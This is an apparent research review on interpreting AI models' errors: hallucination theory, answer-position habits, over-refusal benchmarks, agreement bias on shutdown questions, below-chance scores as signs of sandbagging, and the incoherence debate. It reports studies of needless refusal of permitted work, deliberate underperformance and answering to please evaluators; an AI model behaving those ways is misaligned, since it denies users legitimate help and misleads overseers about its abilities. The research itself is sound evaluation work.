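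In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 errors (16%) were associated and 7,381 (84%) were not. The 16% probably underestimates how many errors use the subject, because many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers and would fail the same test. Some associated errors may not be borrowed, though, since a model that picks an Italian city because a surname sounds Italian also relies on the name.

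The mix depended heavily on how well known the subject was. Cheang and colleagues used visits to Wikipedia pages as a measure of fame.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least known | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Best known | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least known subjects and 29% for the best known. This makes sense if a model must learn something about a person before it can answer with the wrong part of what it learned.

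Associated errors were also harder to detect from the model's internal activity. Detectors ranked an unassociated error as more suspicious than a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, but an associated error only 48% to 69% of the time. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activity mostly shows whether a model is recalling something, and reveals little about whether what it recalls is true. After being trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

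Researchers could get the missing count of default answers by asking models about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. A model has no correct birthplace to recall for an invented person, so a researcher could ask for the birthplaces of 100 invented people and see whether one city keeps appearing. Using names from several countries would show whether the model was basing its answers on how the names sound.

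### Rare facts and rewards for guessing

To explain why a model answers even when it has nothing to recall, Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes false answers unavoidable, and that later stages fail to remove them because tests reward guessing.

Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. If many birthdays appear in the training text exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing used this reasoning to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur only once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new.

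For a model that has only learned to predict text, the 2025 paper proves that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from the true frequencies, and should be small after this stage of training.

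For birthdays, *m* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is 0, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples, the minimum is below 8%. The paper's simpler statement, that the error rate is at least 20% if 20% of the facts are one-offs, therefore holds only for very large collections. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar limit but did not allow for questions or the answer "I don't know".

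Developers could later teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because they choose between models using tests that count "I don't know" as a failure. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave some. When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is a better choice.

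One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 and declining scores 0, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, the expected score from guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the general idea. Giving a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers, without a severe loss of accuracy in larger models.

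The theory has gaps, some of which the 2026 paper acknowledges. Publications usually appear in several places, such as journals and authors' web pages, so few should be one-off facts, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. That may be true, but it is a different explanation from rarity.

The models also kept guessing when the researchers told them the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but their negative scores suggest that they weren't only responding to the stated rules. The models may overestimate their chances of being right, or training may have left a habit of answering that instructions only partly change. Users rarely state a penalty,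 so good behaviour under stated rules might not carry over to ordinary use.

Incentives can explain why a model gives a date instead of declining, but not which date it gives. For birthdays, the theory suggests that wrong answers will be scattered, since no wrong date is more plausible than another. It explains less well why a model would repeatedly place Obama's birth in Chicago.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

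Kang and colleagues offer an explanation that predicts which wrong answer a model will give. During fine-tuning, a model is trained on some questions whose answers it didn't learn in pretraining. It has trouble learning each answer separately, but it can reduce its average error by learning one response, or one mixture of responses, that suits all these questions. They call this a "blind guess" and propose that the model falls back on it for new questions that are equally unfamiliar.

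One experiment used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on three different sets of trivia examples. When every example had its true answer, the model gave more false answers as new questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" examples, but its responses did not depend on how familiar a new question was. The "I don't know" labels therefore had to be attached to the questions the model couldn't answer.

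The first result is surprising because every training answer was true. But the examples paired questions unfamiliar to the model with specific answers it had no way to work out, so it learned to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of rewards directly. A right answer to a multiple-choice question earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, declining also lost 3 points. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for declining, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, declining scored 0, and the model increasingly declined. This is good evidence that rewards can produce guessing, although it comes from one small model. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models has the same cause.

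The idea of a blind guess is easiest to test when there are only a few possible answers. If a model's default is "some plausible city", a researcher would need many answers to see which cities it gives most often. They would also need to know what the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning contained, which commercial developers rarely publish.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

A model can decline unfamiliar questions only if something inside it distinguishes them from familiar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They compared basketball players, films, cities and songs for which the model got at least two facts right with those for which it got every fact wrong.

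Across all four categories, one pattern was active mainly for known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another mainly for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the pattern from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

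Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of units that lead the model to apologise and decline to answer seems to be active by default. Units for familiar names suppress this group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Michael Batkin is an unknown name, so the group stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the units for familiar names, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

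Training made refusal the model's default answer, and the model invents a sport when something removes that default. The default can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some units for familiar names were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead.

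This may explain why models invent references even though most papers aren't one-off facts. The author's name is familiar enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then borrows a well-known paper from the same field. It also fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated errors are most common for well-known subjects. But one invented paper doesn't show how often this happens, and the interventions didn't always work. Activating the units for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The changes also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so this account of the mechanism is probably incomplete.

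### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly on repeated attempts, then placed ordinary text before each question. In one version, the user sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. In another, a student called Alice asked questions and a weaker student called Bob tried to answer them. The model got some of the questions wrong with this text added, and Simhi and colleagues measured how certain it was of those wrong answers.

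Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This was true whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most likely token, or semantic entropy. Fine-tuning raised the certainty of the errors. About a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 in the fine-tuned version.

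Simhi and colleagues found that the confident errors made with the child's text and with the Alice and Bob text overlapped more than they would by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors that occurred with either text occurred with both. Random selections of the same number of errors would have overlapped by less than 4%.

The text about Alice and Bob says that Alice is the smarter student and that Bob only needs to pass, so a model that continues the story might give a wrong answer because Bob would. Such an answer wouldn't show that the model had failed to recall the fact. Wrong answers to the child's text are harder to explain this way, because that text only asks for help.

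False beliefs and the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied can both have low semantic entropy, but changing the wording of a question affects them differently. If a stable false association leads a model to say that Obama was born in Chicago, the model should usually give the same answer to the plain question. The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied disappear when the extra text is removed from the prompt. Asking a question in several different settings can therefore catch some confident errors that asking it ten times in the same words would miss.

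## Can errors on safety evaluations expose default answers?

Safety evaluations test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, avoids prejudice or accepts being switched off. People can disagree about the right answers to these tests, whereas a researcher can usually look up the answer to a trivia question. Many safety evaluations also allow only a few answers, so each wrong one provides little evidence about how the model works.

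Information theory uses bits to measure how much we learn from which wrong answer a model gives. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so a wrong choice gives at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A wrong three-digit number is one of 899 possibilities and can give 9.8 bits, about as much as six wrong choices among four options. The actual amount is usually lower, because models pick some wrong options more often than others. If wrong answers split 80%, 10% and 10% among the three options, each gives an average of 0.92 bits. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so knowing which wrong answer the model gave adds no information.

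Some tests have no wrong answers. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), models choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures.

Researchers can partly avoid both problems by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. If a model chooses an option because of where it appears, moving the options will change its choice, and researchers can check this without an answer key. If it refuses a request because of one word, it will keep refusing when the rest of the sentence makes the request harmless.

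### Always choosing A

Suppose a question has four options, P, Q, R and S, and P is correct. A researcher asks it four times, each time moving the top option to the bottom. The table shows which letter each of four models would choose.

| Model | P Q R S | Q R S P | R S P Q | S P Q R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | A | D | C | B | 100% |
| Wrongly believes Q | B | A | D | C | 0% |
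| Always picks A | A | A | A | A | 25% |
| Guesses | Any | Any | Any | Any | 25% on average |

The last two models have the same expected score, but a model that guesses would choose the same letter all four times on only one question in 64. The model that always picks A chooses P, Q, R and S once each, so its errors depend only on the position of the answers.

A model can also use what it has learned on some questions and default to one option on the rest. If it has learned the answers to 60% of the questions and picks A on the others, it will score 100% when the correct answer is always A and 60% when it is always B. The 40-point gap is the share of questions on which it defaults to A.

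Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models in this way. LLaMA 30B, an early open model, scored 53.1% on a test of general knowledge. Its score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the correct answers were all at C (74.2%) and lowest when they were all at D (60.9%).

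The letter A normally comes first, so a model that favors it could be favoring either the letter or the position. To tell which, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy still varied about as much from letter to letter, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points compared with 5.5 before. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0, which suggests that its preference was mostly for letters. Some other models, including LLaMA 30B, still had a strong preference without letters, so position also affected their answers.

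To correct for the habit, Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing a letter is proportional to

(habit for the letter) × (belief in the option)

A model's habit of favoring one letter changes its answer mainly when the probabilities it assigns to the options based on their content are close. Suppose the habit gives A 40% and each other letter 20%. The correct option is at B, and the model gives it 35% based on content, compared with 25% for the option at A. Multiplying the two percentages for each option gives 0.07 for B and 0.10 for A, so the model picks A. If the content probabilities were 80% for B and 10% for A, the products would be 0.16 and 0.04, and the model would answer correctly.

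This is a particular problem when researchers ask models for opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models had a substantial bias related to the letter A. When averaged over different orders of the options, the answers of models without further training on instructions were close to an even split, whatever the question. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but these models were about evenly divided.

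Readers could easily mistake the even split for an opinion. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that such models best represented people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' own answers in that survey were the closest to an even split, so a model with no opinion would seem to agree with them most.

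### Do current models still have these habits?

Models' position habits are now weaker on questions with few options. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two people trying to persuade someone, and 12 of the models picked the first person between 45% and 58% of the time. Gemma 27B and two versions of DeepSeek V3 picked the second more often. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people had a stronger position habit than the AI agents it tested.

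With enough answers, even a tiny habit is statistically significant. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude made 29,580 choices among five options in scenarios about military escalation. It chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the others 18.8% to 20.0% of the time. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, but picking the first option out of habit on only 2.6% of questions would.

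A habit can also be small on average but matter for particular answers. *CCD-Bench* calls the overall effect of position negligible, but the 17 models it tested chose the response for Eastern Europe more than twice as often when it came first as when it came eighth.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found something similar on a test of social bias that includes an "unknown" option. Reordering the options made the model switch between answering and choosing "unknown" on 7.8% of the questions. These switches largely cancelled out, so using a single order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.2 percentage points. A researcher could therefore ignore the effect of option order when using only the overall score, but not when interpreting individual errors.

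Models still show position bias on long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and most models strongly favoured the early ones. They did so even when the list was numbered backwards, which suggests that position mattered more than the label. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studied models choosing the best of several answers about a video, reports that the bias is smaller in the strongest models but has not disappeared.

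### Refusing because of a word

Refusal can also be a default answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as how to kill a person. The model's answers to both questions in a pair are more informative than either answer alone.

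| Kill a Python process | Kill a person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Refuses | The model responds to the meaning |
| Refuses | Refuses | It reacts to "kill", or refuses most requests |
| Answers | Answers | It rarely refuses |
| Refuses | Answers | Its refusals are erratic |

A third question, how to *stop* a Python process, would distinguish between the two explanations in the second row, because a model that reacts to the word "kill" should answer it.

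| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about harmless settings such as video games, and partly refused the other. Without those instructions, it fully refused the same share of unsafe questions as GPT-4, but it refused far more safe ones. Llama 2's mistakes on safe questions were therefore not an unavoidable result of its caution.

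Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the idea by training models on 256 harmful requests. In each version of the training data, only the roughly 51 responses containing a chosen keyword included a statement of refusal. On harmless questions that used the keyword, the models' false refusals depended partly on the link between the keyword and the refusal. Fixed wording also contributed, since models trained to begin refusals with the same neutral phrase falsely refused more often than models trained only to explain why a request was harmful. The models seem to learn a general response from a repeated pattern, much as Kang and colleagues' models learned a blanket answer to unfamiliar questions.

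The cue for a refusal can be ordinary wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from training requests and kept the rest. In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they refused were more similar to this leftover wording than the ones they answered were.

Prompt format also affects how often models refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models took on personas and judged whether texts were offensive. When the prompt did not require an answer, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Rewording the prompt made little difference on a task about the logical relation between two sentences, so the refusals depended on both subject and format.

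### What over-refusal tests show now

A low rate of false refusals does not show that a model understands which requests are dangerous. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to refuse in a more supportive way. The new version refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe questions, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59% before fine-tuning. A researcher who tested only the safe questions could mistake this general loss of caution for better judgement.

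Studies disagree about whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. We would expect this if models differed mainly in how readily they refuse rather than in how well they recognise danger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot. The average model refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and there was almost no correlation between needless refusal and harmful compliance. These models may have differed more in ability, in which case weak models could have made both kinds of mistake. Within some model families, more cautious versions did refuse more harmless instructions.

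AI agents can also be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back 28.1% of the time when they should have gone ahead, and went ahead only 1.0% of the time when they should have held back. Nearly half of the cases were designed to provoke needless caution, so the 28.1% figure would probably be lower in ordinary work.

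Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise a refusal. Röttger and colleagues tried a program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and it counted GPT-4's sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal. It put GPT-4's refusal rate on safe questions at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% when people read the answers. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which an automatic classifier counted some Claude models as engaging with dangerous requests when they had responded by suggesting sources of support.

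### Refusals that come from outside the model

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains sets of three questions about designing proteins. The task is the same within each set, but the target protein ranges from harmless to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

*Youden's J* measures how well a model distinguishes levels of risk, which its overall share of refusals does not show. It is the share of risky questions the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses 95% of each kind scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky questions, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. But Weidener and colleagues describe even the risky questions as legitimate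 research, so it is debatable whether a perfect model should refuse any of them.

They also found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They conclude that many of these refusals probably came from the company's system for delivering the models, not from the models themselves. This fits what Anthropic says about its newer models. It screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1 with separate classifiers and says these will still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

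According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic reports that the same model very rarely refuses needlessly on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. A filter for particular topics explains this sharp difference more easily than a general tendency to refuse.

These filters can also mix the errors of two models. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the company's tasks. A researcher who attributed every answer to Fable 5 would be inferring its mechanism partly from Opus 4.8's errors.

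### Agreeing and sounding safe

People who answer surveys sometimes agree with whatever the question suggests, which psychologists call *acquiescence* or agreement bias. The usual test is to ask the question again with its meaning reversed. The table applies this test to a question about switching off an AI system, where the evaluator considers accepting shutdown the safe answer.

| Model | Should an AI accept being switched off? | Should an AI resist being switched off? | Safe answers |
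|---|---|---|---|
| Favours accepting | Yes | No | 2 of 2 |
| Favours resisting | No | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Always agrees | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Always disagrees | No | No | 1 of 2 |
| Gives the answer that sounds approved | Yes | No | 2 of 2 |

If the test contained only the second question, a model that always disagreed would look perfectly safe. Asking both questions exposes that default. A model that answers yes to both could still be guessing, since random guesses would produce two yeses a quarter of the time. Ten pairs with two yeses each would be much stronger evidence of a default answer, because guessing would produce them less than once in a million tests.

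Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, measured agreement bias in Llama 2. The 7B model leaned toward agreeing, with an effect of 1.9, while the 13B model leaned away from it, with an effect of −11.9. Adding typos to the same questions changed the 7B model's answers by 3.9 to 4.8, which is more than its agreement bias, and the 13B model's by 5.8 to 9.3. The order of the answers had much larger effects, of 24.9 and 45.8. These are old models, and the results mainly show that a test for agreement needs a baseline for how much any small change affects the answers.

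Reversing the question cannot distinguish the first and last models in the table. A model may answer that an AI should accept being switched off because it would accept this itself, or because it has learned that evaluators prefer this answer. The wording of the options can reveal which answer is preferred.

One way to detect this is to hide the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal tests in which models can sometimes recognise the right answer from the options alone. In its experiment, three models saw only the options for 400 questions, with the right answer moved through all four positions. Averaging over the positions changed the scores by at most about two percentage points, so a preference for certain positions could not explain them. Rotating the options does not remove clues in the options themselves. If a model can pass a safety test without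 seeing the questions, its score is weak evidence of how it would judge a situation.

Another way is to include questions where the answer that sounds responsible is wrong. XSTest does this with a question about killing a Python process, where refusing sounds safe but doesn't help anyone.

### Scoring worse than chance

An extremely low score can be evidence of knowledge. Forensic psychologists use this idea when they suspect someone is faking memory loss. They show the person some items and later ask which of two items the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of the answers right by guessing, but someone who is hiding what they remember may score lower than that by choosing wrong answers on purpose.

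The chance of getting 35 or fewer right out of 100 by guessing is

[C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 35)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. Such a low score therefore suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. Two-option questions work well here, although the choice of wrong answer reveals nothing on any one of them. Getting ten out of ten wrong by guessing has a probability of 0.1% with two options, but 5.6% with four.

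Researchers can apply the same test to a model, but a misleading cue can also push its score below chance. A pupil who thinks that 4.63 is larger than 4.8 because 63 is larger than 8 would get every such pair wrong without knowing or hiding the right answer. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by adding pairs such as 4.83 and 4.6, where the same rule gives the right answer. The pupil would get these right, while someone avoiding correct answers would still get most of them wrong. A preference for one answer position can also lower the score, since a model that always picks A will score 0% if the correct answer is always B.

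The number of models tested also matters. If 500 models were only guessing, about one of them would score 35 or less by luck.

The test can also miss deliberate underperformance, because a model that chooses answers by their position among the options scores close to chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that models told to do badly may do this.

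### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They asked models each question at least 30 times and used the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance divided by the total error.

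They use three methods to split the error, with similar results, and calculate error-incoherence for two of them. One of those two represents each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and uses the squared distances between these lists. The table shows the results for one question with four options.

| What the model does | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
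|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Is wrong one time in ten, always with the same option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

If a model gets a question wrong a share *e* of the time and always picks the same wrong option, its score is 1 − *e*, which rises automatically as the model improves. This always applies to two-option questions, because they have only one wrong option. Evenly distributed guesses on such a question score only 0.5, while a model that is usually right scores 0.9.

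Across many questions, the measure can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. A model that is wrong 10% of the time on every two-option question scores 0.9, while one that is always wrong on a tenth of the questions and always right on the others scores 0.

The score also depends on whether the researcher changes the order of the options between attempts. If the order is fixed, a model that always picks A scores 0 on the questions it gets wrong. If the order rotates, the model picks each option equally often and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The researcher then can't distinguish this habit from guessing without also recording which letter the model picks.

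Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was inconsistent. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts.

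One safety question was whether a model would mind being disconnected. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, so a single answer would be poor evidence of a wish to survive. When models answered freely instead of choosing from options, the researchers had no agreed right answer to measure bias against, so they measured only how much the answers varied.

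The consistency of errors showed no clear trend with model size. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, and the second trend was noisy. Error-incoherence rose more clearly with ability in two other settings, but neither is strong evidence about large language models. One was a survey of 15 people, some of whom ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. The other used tiny networks trained to imitate a mathematical procedure.

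Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The blogger RobertM replies in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence doesn't support this. It would rate a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance as highly incoherent even if the model almost never failed, and would rate a broken model that always gave the same answer as coherent.

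In the discussion of that post, the researchers who wrote the paper accepted the point about the broken model. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and they revised their own blog post. They still say the link with longer reasoning is extremely robust, and argue that the measure describes what failures look like and was never meant to show how often they happen.

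*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why errors vary more after long reasoning. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could support any of them. The questions would then produce this pattern in any model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

### Towards an error taxonomy for safety evaluations

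No one seems to have published a full taxonomy of errors on safety evaluations that ties each class of error to a possible cause and a chance baseline, but partial ones exist. For example, Weidener and colleagues cite a list of 16 kinds of refusal that separates cases where a model refuses because it cannot do something from cases where it refuses because it should not.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes three causes of unsafe actions by AI agents. An agent may lose track of a warning it has read, fail to look for a danger it could have discovered, or understand the situation and choose badly. Repeating the warning just before the decision should fix the first failure, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information should fix the second. The post predicts that few failures would remain after both changes but does not test this.

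The evidence on defaults suggests some further classes.

| Possible cause | Pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position or letter habit | The choice follows the position or letter | Rotate the options, then shuffle or remove the letters |
| Revealing wording | The model picks the approved option without the question | Hide the question, or make that option wrong |
| Reaction to a word | The model refuses safe and unsafe versions alike | Ask the safe question without the word |
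| Filter outside the model | Refusals cluster in one subject and look identical | Check the reason codes and compare ways of accessing the model |
| Agreement | The model says yes to a question and its reverse | Reverse many questions |
| Misleading cue or deliberate avoidance | The score is below chance | Add questions where the cue gives the right answer |
| Lost or missing information | The agent acts unsafely | Repeat the warning, or offer a way to ask |
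| Different judgement | The answer survives all these changes | Compare the model's reasons with those behind the answer key |

One answer can fit several rows. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it may be reacting to the word "kill", or an outside filter may have blocked the answer. Asking how to stop the process instead would not distinguish these causes if the filter also reacts to "kill". Researchers would therefore need to run several tests on the same questions and repeat each test. Nobody seems to have counted how many errors on a safety evaluation fall into each class.

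The errors in the last row matter most for safety but are the hardest to interpret. A model that refuses to describe a massacre for a television script, however the request is worded, may have misjudged the request. Röttger and colleagues point out that a developer might want this refusal, because people could disguise dangerous requests as fiction. Whether the refusal is an error therefore depends on what the developer wants.
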